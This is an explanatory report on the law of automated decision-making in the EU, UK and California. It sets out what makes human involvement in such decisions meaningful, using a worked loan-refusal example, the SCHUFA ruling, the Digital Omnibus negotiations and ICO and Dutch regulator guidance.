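# Meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making and the redesign of fully automated processes

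## Automated decisions and the three places where law asks for a person

Automated decision-making (ADM) means using automated processing to make decisions about people. Banks use it to grant or refuse credit, employers to sort job applicants, and public agencies to check who qualifies for a benefit. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, among other places, the law treats such a decision differently when no human took a real part in it.

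An online loan refusal shows how this can happen. An applicant enters her income, rent and employer on a bank's website. The bank's software fetches her repayment history from a credit bureau, and a statistical model turns the data into a score that estimates how likely she is to repay. Her score is below the bank's minimum, so a few minutes later the software sends her a rejection letter. No employee has looked at the application. This applicant is invented, but *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) gives a scoring model's refusal of a loan within minutes as a typical example.

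The bank is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for the decision. Scoring the applicant is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The refusal is a significant decision, one that has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of draft guidance on the British version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), includes automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples. The ICO, or Information Commissioner's Office, was the UK's data protection regulator when it published the draft in March 2026. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (2026) announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* that a new body took over the ICO's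 functions on 30 September, with the same powers.

The refusal is also an adverse decision, meaning one that goes against the person. A decision can be significant without being adverse. For example, the ICO counts approval of a benefit or visa as a legal effect, as well as refusal. But the sections of the Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), which apply to British police and other law enforcement bodies, treat a decision as significant only if its effect is adverse.

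Nobody at the bank weighed the case, so the refusal is a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human had a meaningful part. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) uses "ADM" only for decisions that are both solely automated and significant. Everyday use is much broader, so any count of ADM decisions depends on which meaning is used.

### Involvement, intervention and oversight

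People can enter the loan process at several points, with different legal consequences at each.

| Point in the process | What a person might do there | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Analysts choose the data, build the model and set the minimum score | No involvement in the applicant's decision |
| Data entry | A clerk types in the application | No involvement in the applicant's decision |
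| After the score, before the letter | A loan officer examines the case and can change the outcome | Meaningful human involvement |
| After the letter | A reviewer re-examines the refusal at the applicant's request | Human intervention |
| Across all applications | Staff monitor the results, correct the model or switch it off | Human oversight |

The ICO excludes designers because they work long before anyone applies and cannot change a specific outcome. When a clerk only enters data, the system makes the decision.

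Meaningful human involvement is a person's real influence on an individual decision before it takes effect. The loan officer must take part while the recommendation can still change, and must have the authority and understanding to change it. Involvement is a test of which rules apply more than a duty. If the officer takes a real part, the refusal is no longer solely automated and the special rules don't apply. If the bank leaves the officer out, UK law usually still allows the refusal, provided the bank offers the applicant certain safeguards. In the EU, the bank also needs one of three legal exceptions.

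Human intervention, one of those safeguards, is a review by a person after a solely automated decision, usually at the affected person's request. The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), in its current form, lists it beside information about the decision, a chance to make representations and a way to contest the outcome. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explicitly warns against confusing intervention with involvement. The applicant might point out, for example, that the missed payment on her record belongs to someone else, and the reviewer would need both the data behind the score and her new evidence. By then she has already been refused the loan and may have lost the car or flat it was for.

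Human oversight is the ability of people to understand, monitor, correct and stop a system as a whole. It covers the lending model and everything around it, and it can begin without a complaint from an applicant. The Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, says in general terms that as automation increases, organisations need to show that they understand and oversee the systems they build, buy or use. At the bank, oversight would be the work of staff who notice that refusals have doubled since a software update and who can suspend the model while they find out why.

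Suppose the bank has an employee examine one refusal in fifty. The ICO does not accept these spot checks as meaningful involvement, because nobody checks the other forty-nine. It does not accept them as intervention either, because the applicant has to initiate that. The checks may still be quite useful as oversight. A bank that reports them to its lawyers as "human review" is describing a real activity but has misjudged which rules apply to it.

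Good human involvement at one point does not make up for its absence at another. A well-supervised model still produces solely automated decisions if nobody looks at the individual files, and a loan officer who reads every file may miss a fault that appears only across thousands of them. The duties are usefully linked in one way. The ICO wants controllers to track the outcomes of reviews, because regularly overturned decisions may indicate a defect in the system.

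### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

These rules go back to France's data protection law of 6 January 1978. Article 2, in the definitive text of the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricted the use of automated processing in decisions that involved assessing human behaviour. Courts could not base such decisions on processing that defined a person's profile or personality. Administrative bodies and private firms could use such processing, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them.

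Article 15 of the EU's Data Protection Directive of October 1995 required member states to give every person a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1995). Fewer than a handful of countries had comparable rules before the EU took up the idea, according to the legal scholar Bygrave (2000) in *Minding the machine*. The right applied to decisions that had legal or significant effects and were based solely on automated processing "intended to evaluate certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness. An earlier draft had covered only adverse decisions. The final version dropped the word "adverse", but Bygrave thought it extremely doubtful that the article would reach a purely beneficial decision.

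Article 15 would have given the loan applicant little protection. A bank could take a solely automated decision when entering into a contract if it granted the customer's request or had suitable measures to protect her interests, "such as arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". The text did not include a right to have a human review the refusal. On Bygrave's reading, a controller that faced a successful objection had to critically re-examine the criteria behind the decision but did not have to change them.

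Bygrave quotes two reasons the European Commission gave while the directive was being drafted. One, given for the first proposal of 1990, was participation. People have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and they cannot do so when a powerful institution decides on the basis of their "data shadow" alone. The other was accountability. The Commission feared that human decision-makers would give a computer's result too much weight because of its "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and so abdicate responsibility. This is an early description of what researchers now call automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. It is also an awkward argument for requiring a person, because the danger arises when a person is present.

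Bygrave added dignity to these reasons. He suggested that being judged by a machine could, at least in some circumstances, be an injury even without material loss. Another reason, the correction of errors, is implicit in the French right to contest the reasoning, and Bygrave's loan example illustrates it. A bank's automated service offers a customer a loan on terms she finds acceptable. The program has ignored details of her life that would have earned her a larger loan on better terms, but she has no way of knowing this and so no reason to complain.

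These reasons support different duties. If it is wrong for a machine to judge a person at all, a review after the letter is sent comes too late. If the aim is to catch mistakes, a later review may work nearly as well as an earlier one, but only for people who realise that something went wrong. Bygrave's satisfied customer would not ask for intervention. A loan officer, or staff who tested the program on a range of customers, might have helped her before the offer went out.

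The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018, kept the basic right in its Article 22 but dropped the condition that the processing must evaluate personal aspects and added the words "including profiling". It also added explicit consent to contract and legal authorisation as grounds for exception. A controller that relies on contract or consent must now, at a minimum, let the affected person ask for "human intervention", give her side of the case and challenge the outcome. EU law thus explicitly required human review after a decision, which the 1995 text had not mentioned. The UK replaced its copy of Article 22 with more permissive rules in February 2026, but kept human intervention among the safeguards.

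### How common automated decisions are

Few UK businesses report using ADM. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, relies on a 2024 government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using it. Among large businesses (at least 250 employees), the figure was 10%. Yet 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers would increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

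A share of businesses is a poor guide to the number of people affected, because one large lender or government department can make decisions about millions of people. By November 2025, more than 100 tools were on the register where central government bodies must list algorithmic systems that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. They included tools for Universal Credit risk scoring and child maintenance compliance, though not every tool on the register makes decisions on its own.

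The definition of ADM also affects how many systems are counted. The ICO cites a 2024 Bank of England survey in which 75% of financial firms used AI and 55% of their AI applications involved ADM, but only 2% of the ADM uses were fully autonomous. The 55% figure must therefore include many systems in which a person still plays some part, and the ICO's definition would exclude any in which that part is meaningful.

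The ICO notes in the impact assessment that many organisations call their systems "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics", and it takes this as a sign that people remain involved and that true ADM is uncommon. However, Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that many employers described their recruitment tools as decision support, while the regulator's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. If firms in other sectors make the same mistake, the 1% figure is too low. The figure is also two years old, from a time when few businesses had AI systems that could carry out a whole process.

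### AI agents and the location of the decision

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026), which describes the ICO's early thinking, explains that developers build agents by connecting a language model or similar system to resources such as databases, memory and a computer's operating system.

Suppose the bank hands the loan application to an agent. The agent requests the applicant's bank statements, excludes her freelance earnings from her income because it classes them as irregular, looks up her credit score, and drafts a recommendation to refuse the loan. A loan officer reads the draft and approves it. The officer formally made the decision, but the agent may have determined the outcome several steps earlier by excluding the freelance earnings. The officer saw only a low income figure and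 no reason to question it.

The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that a controller that misidentifies the actual decision can easily misjudge whether a person was involved at the right point. This problem predates agents. Bygrave observed in 2000 that decisions can be hard to distinguish from the suggestions and advice that precede them, and that calling something "advice" does not by itself exempt it from the rules. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit bureau's score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo reports. A single score is at least an obvious place to look for the decision, but an agent may make dozens of small choices in one case, in a different order each time, and any of them might turn out to have determined the outcome.

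The ICO expects AI agents to increase the use of ADM. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) describes the regulator's call for evidence on agents, which ran from 8 October to 20 November 2026 and included ADM as one of six themes. The responses will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM. In mid-November the Information Commission still listed its ADM guidance as forthcoming.

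## When a decision counts as automated, and what follows

The rules on ADM apply only if a system makes a decision about a person, the decision is significant, and it is solely automated. The ICO sets out this test for the UK, and Article 22 of the GDPR contains the same three elements. If any element is missing, the controller must still obey the rest of data protection law but does not owe the person the special safeguards.

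### What counts as a decision

Neither the GDPR nor its UK version defines "decision". The ICO reads the word broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. But it excludes the automatic application of a simple rule that a human has already set. In one of its examples, a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept, so when the system rejects a card, it is carrying out the owner's decision.

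The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform for expensive properties. Its software analyses a person's letting history, ratings from previous landlords, payment behaviour and other signals, then allows or blocks the lease. The software makes the decision because it assesses how risky the person is.

The bank's loan refusal is like the lettings case because, although analysts chose the minimum score, the model determines whether each applicant meets it. A ban on loans to anyone under 18 would be more like the card case, because the software only has to check a date of birth.

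Many real systems are harder to classify. A lender might automatically refuse anyone who has been in a job for less than six months, has moved house three times in two years or earns less than a set amount. Each is a simple rule written by a human, but together they sort people by risk much as a model would. The ICO does not say when a collection of rules becomes an evaluation.

The distinction is also open to a legal objection, because by requiring "some kind of evaluation or analysis of personal information", the ICO brings back part of the evaluation condition that the GDPR dropped from the 1995 directive. Blunt rules can do as much harm as models. A bank that automatically refused everyone in a certain postcode could argue that a human had made the decision when writing the rule, although no human had considered any of the applicants.

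### When a credit score is the decision

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her access to her data and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined how it calculated scores, but it withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

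The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. It reasoned that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a probability, and that scoring was clearly profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

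The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation of the scoring only from the bank, which usually does not know how the bureau's model works. The bureau does know, but those provisions would not require it to tell her.

The Court gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score. Following the score in "almost all cases" is enough, but the position is much less clear for a bank that approves a third of its low-scoring applicants after properly reviewing their files. Article 22 can still apply to the bureau when a loan officer at the bank handles the application. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the bureau may have made the decision before the officer opened the file. The bureau then needs its own legal ground, although it typically has no contract with the applicant.

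The EU ruling was made after 2020, so British courts may take it into account but need not follow it. They could reach a similar result, since a score fits the ICO's definition of a decision as a conclusion that may influence someone's actions.

### Whether the decision is significant

A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect. The ICO's examples of legal effects include setting a tax bill and issuing a fine. A similarly significant effect has an equivalent impact on a person's circumstances, behaviour, opportunities or choices. Refusing a loan qualifies, but recommending a film usually does not.

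Whether a decision is significant can depend on its context. An automatic freeze on a bank account after a fraud alert can be significant because of its knock-on effects. The ICO also describes an online game that profiles children as they play and offers them personalised advantages to keep them playing. Each offer is trivial, but the ICO considers this manipulation of children's choices likely to be significant.

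The same decision may affect some people much more than others. A credit limit £200 lower than expected may be a nuisance to one customer but leave another unable to pay for a car repair. In the ICO's view, a controller that cannot confidently tell such people apart should apply the safeguards to everyone. This makes it risky for a large lender to build a process around the typical customer.

### Whether the decision is solely automated

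The *Data (Use and Access) Act* (2025), which rewrote the UK rules, defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The GDPR refers only to decisions "based solely on automated processing", but EU regulators have long held that token human involvement does not exempt a decision from that category.

Two of the ICO's workplace examples show the difference. In one, an algorithm predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift, which is ADM because nobody reviews the result. In the other, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has repeatedly been late, and the decision has meaningful human involvement because a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning.

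The Act also requires anyone assessing human involvement to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. The ICO explains that profiling is often complex, which makes its results hard for a reviewer to explain or challenge. For example, a loan officer who sees only a score of 540 is much less able to explain or challenge the result than a manager who sees a list of late arrivals.

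The Act also lets the Secretary of State make regulations on which cases do or do not meaningfully involve a human, and on which kinds of decision are similarly significant. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. A future government could therefore bring a class of lending decisions under the rules, or remove it, without passing a new Act.

The Act applies a much weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A bank that gave an officer a reject button she never pressed would meet that standard but fail the ordinary test.

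### The EU prohibition and its exceptions

Once all three elements are present, EU and UK law diverge. Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions. The Court in SCHUFA treated this as a prohibition in principle, so a controller can break it even if nobody objects. Article 22(2) allows three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
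- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Stricter conditions apply to special category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religion, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A controller may base an exempted decision on such data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest set out in law, and must have suitable safeguards in either case.

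A lender would most naturally rely on the contract exception, whose scope depends largely on how "necessary" is read. On a strict reading, automation is hardly ever necessary, because a bank can always hire people to read applications, so the exception almost never applies. On a looser reading, automation is necessary if the bank cannot practically handle the volume of applications in any other way. In guidelines adopted in 2018, EU data protection authorities favour a narrow interpretation but accept that volume can make routine human involvement impractical. A lender with forty applications a day therefore has a weaker case for the exception than one with forty thousand.

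Consent must be freely given, and an applicant who can get a loan only by agreeing to an automated decision has little real choice. A bank that relies on consent may therefore need to let applicants who decline have a person decide their application instead.

### The UK's change from prohibition to permission

Since 5 February 2026, under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a British bank no longer has to find an exception before making significant decisions solely by automated means. It may rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests, as long as it provides the required safeguards.

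The first of two remaining restrictions applies to decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data. The bank then needs either explicit consent to the use of all the personal data behind the decision or a substantial public interest condition. If it relies on that condition, the decision must also be necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law. This could surprise lenders, because the restriction may apply even if the bank never asked the applicant about her health or union membership. For example, the bank may use a model that infers something about either from payments to a clinic or a trade union on her bank statements.

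The second restriction is that the Act bars controllers from relying on "recognised legitimate interests" for ADM. These are purposes in the public interest that Parliament has approved in advance, and a controller that relies on one does not have to weigh it against the effect on the person. A bank that automatically freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud therefore has to use another ground, such as ordinary legitimate interests, and weigh the effect on its customers.

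Under separate rules, police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards where necessary, for instance to avoid prejudicing an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The law requires this review without a request because a suspect who doesn't know about the decision cannot ask for one.

### California's notice and opt-out

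California regulates automated decisions through consumer protection law. The state's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) in September 2025, under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The regulations require businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions to comply by 1 January 2027.

The regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace or "substantially replace" human decision-making. The second phrase is no wider than the European test, because a tool substantially replaces human decision-making only if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered tools that substantially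 facilitated a human decision, which would have included many scoring systems used by loan officers.

California also lists which decisions are significant instead of using a general test. The list covers financial or lending services, housing, education, employment and healthcare. It excludes advertising, so the ICO's example of the children's game would probably fall outside it.

A covered business must give notice before it uses the technology, explain a decision to a consumer who asks, and offer a way to opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some uses in hiring, admissions and the allocation of work are also exempt from the opt-out requirement if they meet certain conditions.

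Although lending is on the list, many bank loans fall outside these rules. The underlying statute exempts personal information subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal privacy law for financial institutions, and that law normally covers a consumer's loan application to a bank. The regulations are likely to matter more to employers, landlords and colleges.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

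The EU may also loosen its rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) includes the Commission's proposed version of Article 22. That version would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a rule that such decisions "may be based solely on automated processing" only if one of three conditions is met.

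The three conditions repeated the existing exceptions but added that a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". This addition mattered more than the change from a ban with three exceptions to a permission limited to three cases. Both forms allow the same conduct, although courts tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The new words would have settled the argument over necessity in the bank's favour, because it would no longer matter that a loan officer could have made the decision.

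The Commission said it wanted legal certainty, as part of a broader aim of cutting compliance costs. Businesses have a reasonable complaint about the present text. If the mere possibility of human review defeats the contract exception, a lender cannot safely rely on that exception to offer instant credit, however accurate its model and however good its appeals process. Its lawyers may then recommend adding an employee who routinely approves refusals, which costs money and does little for applicants.

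In *Beyond Simplification*, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society organisations, argues that the proposal would turn a prohibition into a permission and make automation the default in areas such as employment and credit, and that human intervention could become a formality. EDRi also disputes that the package as a whole is mainly for small firms, because many of the amendments would benefit organisations with extensive data infrastructure. It argues that changes to substantive rights need a full legislative proposal and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights.

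EDRi's warning about defaults is a prediction, and Britain's more permissive rules are too new to test it. The point about necessity is stronger, because Article 22 currently gives a lender some reason to ask whether a person could take the decision, and the Commission's wording would remove that reason.

The Council, in which the governments of the member states negotiate, appeared to remove the amendment to Article 22 from its draft of February 2026. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). But according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the Council's presidency then reinstated the amendment in another form at the request of several delegations, preserving the prohibition and leaving the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged.

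The looser test of necessity moved to recital 38, part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but cannot override the law's articles. Under that recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a revised draft of 21 May, automation can be necessary for a contract even if a human could also take the decision. If several automated methods are equally effective, the controller should use the less intrusive one. This test compares only automated methods, so it would not oblige a bank to prefer a loan officer. The draft therefore restored the form of the prohibition that EDRi had defended but kept much of what the Commission wanted for contracts.

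Some industry groups also wanted the Council to slow down, though their complaint was about the package as a whole. FEDMA's industry appeal of 24 June, *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026), urged governments not to sacrifice competitiveness for speed. According to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, a notice from a Czech industry association, the Council took the file off its agenda at the end of June after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time. Two committees of the European Parliament published a joint draft report the same week, and it largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

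The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its terms on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but does not mention Article 22, so the May wording may have changed. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Negotiations can begin only after that, so the current Article 22 remains in force for now.

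### One loan refusal under three regimes

The table applies each set of rules to the bank's online loan refusal.

| | EU | UK | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules apply? | Yes, and the credit bureau's score may be a decision too | Yes | Often not, because of the exemption for financial data; the answers below assume that they do |
| May the bank leave out the loan officer? | Only under the contract, legal authorisation or consent exception | Usually yes | Yes, after giving notice |
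| What must it offer the applicant? | Under the contract or consent exception, at least human intervention and a chance to give her view and contest the refusal | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the refusal | An explanation on request, and either an opt-out or an appeal to a human |
| When must it redesign the process? | When no exception applies, or there is no route to a human reviewer | When it lacks the safeguards or breaches a restriction | When it lacks the notice, the explanation, or both the opt-out and the appeal |
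| What can it choose? | Whether to involve an officer earlier, if an exception applies | Whether to involve an officer earlier, in most cases | Whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal, or to involve an officer from the start |

Of the three, the EU is the most likely to require a person's involvement before the letter goes out. If the bank cannot show that automation is necessary for the contract, has no law to rely on and has not obtained valid consent, it must either give a loan officer a real part in the decision or stop making decisions this way. If the looser recital becomes law, lenders would face that choice less often. The recital would help much less where no contract is in prospect, as with many decisions by public authorities, which generally need a law authorising the automation.

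In the UK, the bank can usually keep the automated refusal and add human review afterwards. Its main design problem is staffing that review to handle the requests it receives. If the refusal relies on special category data, a better appeals process would not fix the problem. The bank would have to remove the data from the model, meet one of the legal conditions or bring in an officer before the decision.

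If a bank chooses California's opt-out option, it needs a second process that can decide applications entirely without the tool. With the appeal option, the bank can run every application through the tool and have people review only the refusals that applicants challenge. The appeal will often be cheaper, but an applicant can use it only after she has been turned down.

A bank that operates in all three places could avoid these differences by having a loan officer decide each case before the letter goes out. Its own refusals would then fall outside all three sets of rules, but only if the officer's involvement was meaningful.

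## What makes human involvement meaningful

If a loan officer accepts whatever the model recommends without looking at the file, the bank's refusals are still covered by the rules on automated decision-making in the UK, the EU and California. Regulators in all three places describe what she must do for her involvement to count as meaningful in similar terms, but they differ on how far she has to look beyond the model's own data.

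### The ICO's five criteria

In its draft guidance of March 2026, the ICO says that the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

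Influence and authority overlap, but a bank officer can have one without the other. She might write comments that her manager usually follows, which gives her influence but no authority to change the result. Or the bank's policy might give her the authority to overturn any refusal, while its software gives her no way to do so.

The list is not exhaustive. The ICO expects the person to apply it to each decision, so neither spot checks nor the work of the system's designers is enough.

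A person must also review the decision before it takes effect. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's system profiles customers' spending and repayments and decides in real time whether to offer each customer a higher credit limit. Staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO finds no meaningful human involvement, because the system makes and carries out the decision by itself.

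These criteria may still change. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on 29 May, and the final guidance was still forthcoming in mid-November.

### The lateness warning, changed one fact at a time

The ICO gives few details of its lateness example, in which a human resources manager reviews a flagged employee's clocking-in data before deciding to issue a warning. Suppose the manager sees the clock times before any warning goes out, knows how the system records them, can look up approved absences and is free to decide against a warning.

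If the system instead emails the warning immediately and the manager checks it on Friday, her involvement comes too late to be meaningful. She may withdraw the warning, but the employee has already received it.

A reviewer who sees a case in time still cannot influence the result if her screen offers only an "acknowledge" button, however carefully she studies the data. A "reject" button would not help if head office insisted on a warning for every flag, because she would have no authority to use it. A reviewer may also not know how to correct the system. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), gives the example of a manager who gets an automated alert about an underperforming employee. He sees immediately that the system has named the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change anything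 in it.

Next, suppose the manager has full authority but doesn't know that the clock at one entrance runs six minutes fast. Her employer never trained her on the system's faults, so she treats every flag as proof of lateness. Or suppose she understands the system well but sees only a name and the word "late". In another of the Dutch examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in after his colleagues, and a reviewer quickly notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. A reviewer without access to his calendar would have missed it.

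The number of cases matters too. If the system produces 400 flags a month and the manager reads 40, the other 360 warnings are automated. If she opens all 400 in an hour, she has nine seconds for each. The ICO's five criteria don't include time, but she can hardly consider the relevant data in nine seconds.

If a predicted "reliability score" replaced the count of late arrivals, her involvement could still be meaningful. But like the loan officer with her score of 540, she would find the score harder to explain or challenge, so the training and data criteria would be harder to meet.

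Even if the manager issues a warning every time, her involvement may still be meaningful, since clock records are usually right. But in an earlier blog post, which Data Protection Report summarises, the ICO took the view that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The manager's notes would then be the employer's best evidence that she had done so, which is a good reason to follow the ICO's advice to keep a record of how the person took part.

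If the employer removed the manager altogether, it could argue that the system was only applying a simple rule set by a human, like a shop's rule about which payment cards it accepts, and so was not making a decision. The ICO does not say whether an automatic warning after three late arrivals would count as a decision.

### Why the Dutch tax service needed evidence

The Dutch tax service, the Belastingdienst, has had trouble proving human involvement. It uses automated tools to select tax returns and benefit applications for closer attention. In April 2024 the government asked the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), how Article 22 applied to these tools. The AP replied in October with *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

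According to the Belastingdienst, the authority has raised concerns about these tools. It questioned whether the service could adequately show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful, and it found that possible discrimination was not regularly investigated. It also found that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the service could not yet demonstrate it.

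The last concern could mean that officials are not really examining the selected files, or that they are examining them carefully but leaving no record that an outsider could check. A regulator may be unable to tell which is happening, so an organisation with diligent reviewers and poor records can face the same criticism as one with no real review.

### How the European, Dutch and Californian tests compare

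The ICO's criteria closely resemble those in the EU data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on Article 22. Under those guidelines, a controller cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) turned these few sentences into a practical guide. It consulted on a draft in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The AP uses "meaningful human intervention" mainly to mean a person's part in a decision before it is final, known in British guidance as "involvement". The guide groups its questions under people, technology and design, process, and governance.

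California's three-part definition of human involvement became final when the state approved the regulations (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency says it defined involvement so that businesses could work out whether the rules cover their technology (*Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, 2025).

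| | EU guidelines (2018) | ICO draft (2026) | Dutch guidance (2025) | California (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the decision | Required | Required | Required, and usable in practice | Required |
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | General understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results | Knowing how to use and interpret the output |
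| Information to consider | All relevant data | Relevant data and factors behind the decision | All relevant factors, including ones the algorithm lacks | The output and other relevant information |
| Timing | Controller should record the stage at which a person takes part | Before the decision is applied | Before the final decision, at one or more points | Not stated separately |
| Time and workload | Not stated | Not among the five criteria | Enough time and a manageable workload | Implied by the duty to analyse the output |

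All four sources require authority, understanding and attention to relevant information. An officer who applies all three in each case, before the bank decides, is likely to satisfy any of the four sources. The differences between the sources matter most to organisations that want to meet only the minimum requirements.

The ICO and the AP differ mainly on what information a reviewer should consider. The ICO refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based". A loan officer who carefully checked the same figures the model used could arguably satisfy that wording. The AP wants reviewers to be free to judge whether something else matters, and warns that the decision may otherwise still count as solely automated. It gives the example of an algorithm that treats an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has misplaced a comma. An algorithm may likewise flag an empty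 address field when the person's address is under official protection.

Giving a reviewer more information is not always better. The AP notes that a request for extra details can burden the person concerned, and that privacy law limits what a reviewer may collect. In its report on recruitment, which drew on more than 30 employers, the ICO considered it good practice to show hiring managers only relevant information about candidates, because this may reduce unintended bias (Inside Privacy, 2026). A bank should therefore let the officer ask about an applicant's irregular income without showing her the applicant's entire spending history.

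### What the Dutch guidance adds

The AP focuses more than the others on the conditions in which reviewers work. Its draft cites Ben Wagner's 2019 study of content moderators on a large social network, who were poorly paid and typically had only a few seconds to decide on each item an algorithm had flagged. Wagner concluded that it would be hard to call them decision-makers, and that part of the reason for employing them was to suggest human control where there was very little.

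The moderators formally met the authority criterion because they could remove or keep a post, but their employer's targets left them little chance to use that authority well. The AP sets no minimum time per case because the right amount depends on the decision, but it asks organisations how many cases their reviewers handle each day and whether there is a quota.

Pressure can also come from the organisation's financial interests. In one of the draft's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. Reviewers may still be free to approve any particular claim, but the instruction affects all their decisions. The draft also warns that reviewers may hesitate to overrule an algorithm if their employer punishes mistakes harshly or has a strict hierarchy.

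The AP also considers how a system's presentation can influence the person using it. A fraud score shown in red suggests guilt before the reviewer has read anything, and the reviewer may judge everything that follows against a label such as "potential fraudster". One suggested remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output, then compare their decisions with it. Another is to mix randomly chosen people with those the algorithm has selected, so that reviewers cannot assume every file has a problem.

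Some decisions may need more than one reviewer. A doctor may know a disease well but know little about the statistics behind a diagnostic tool. For such cases, the AP suggests a "team in the loop", in which subject specialists work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. This would make the training criterion easier to meet, but it would be expensive for a bank handling thousands of small loans.

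A team cannot help if nobody understands how the system reaches its results. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents to the Dutch consultation argued that meaningful intervention becomes impossible when an algorithm relies on incomprehensible data and processes. Drawing on the ICO's earlier blog post, Data Protection Report similarly suggested that many machine-learning systems might never allow the required involvement.

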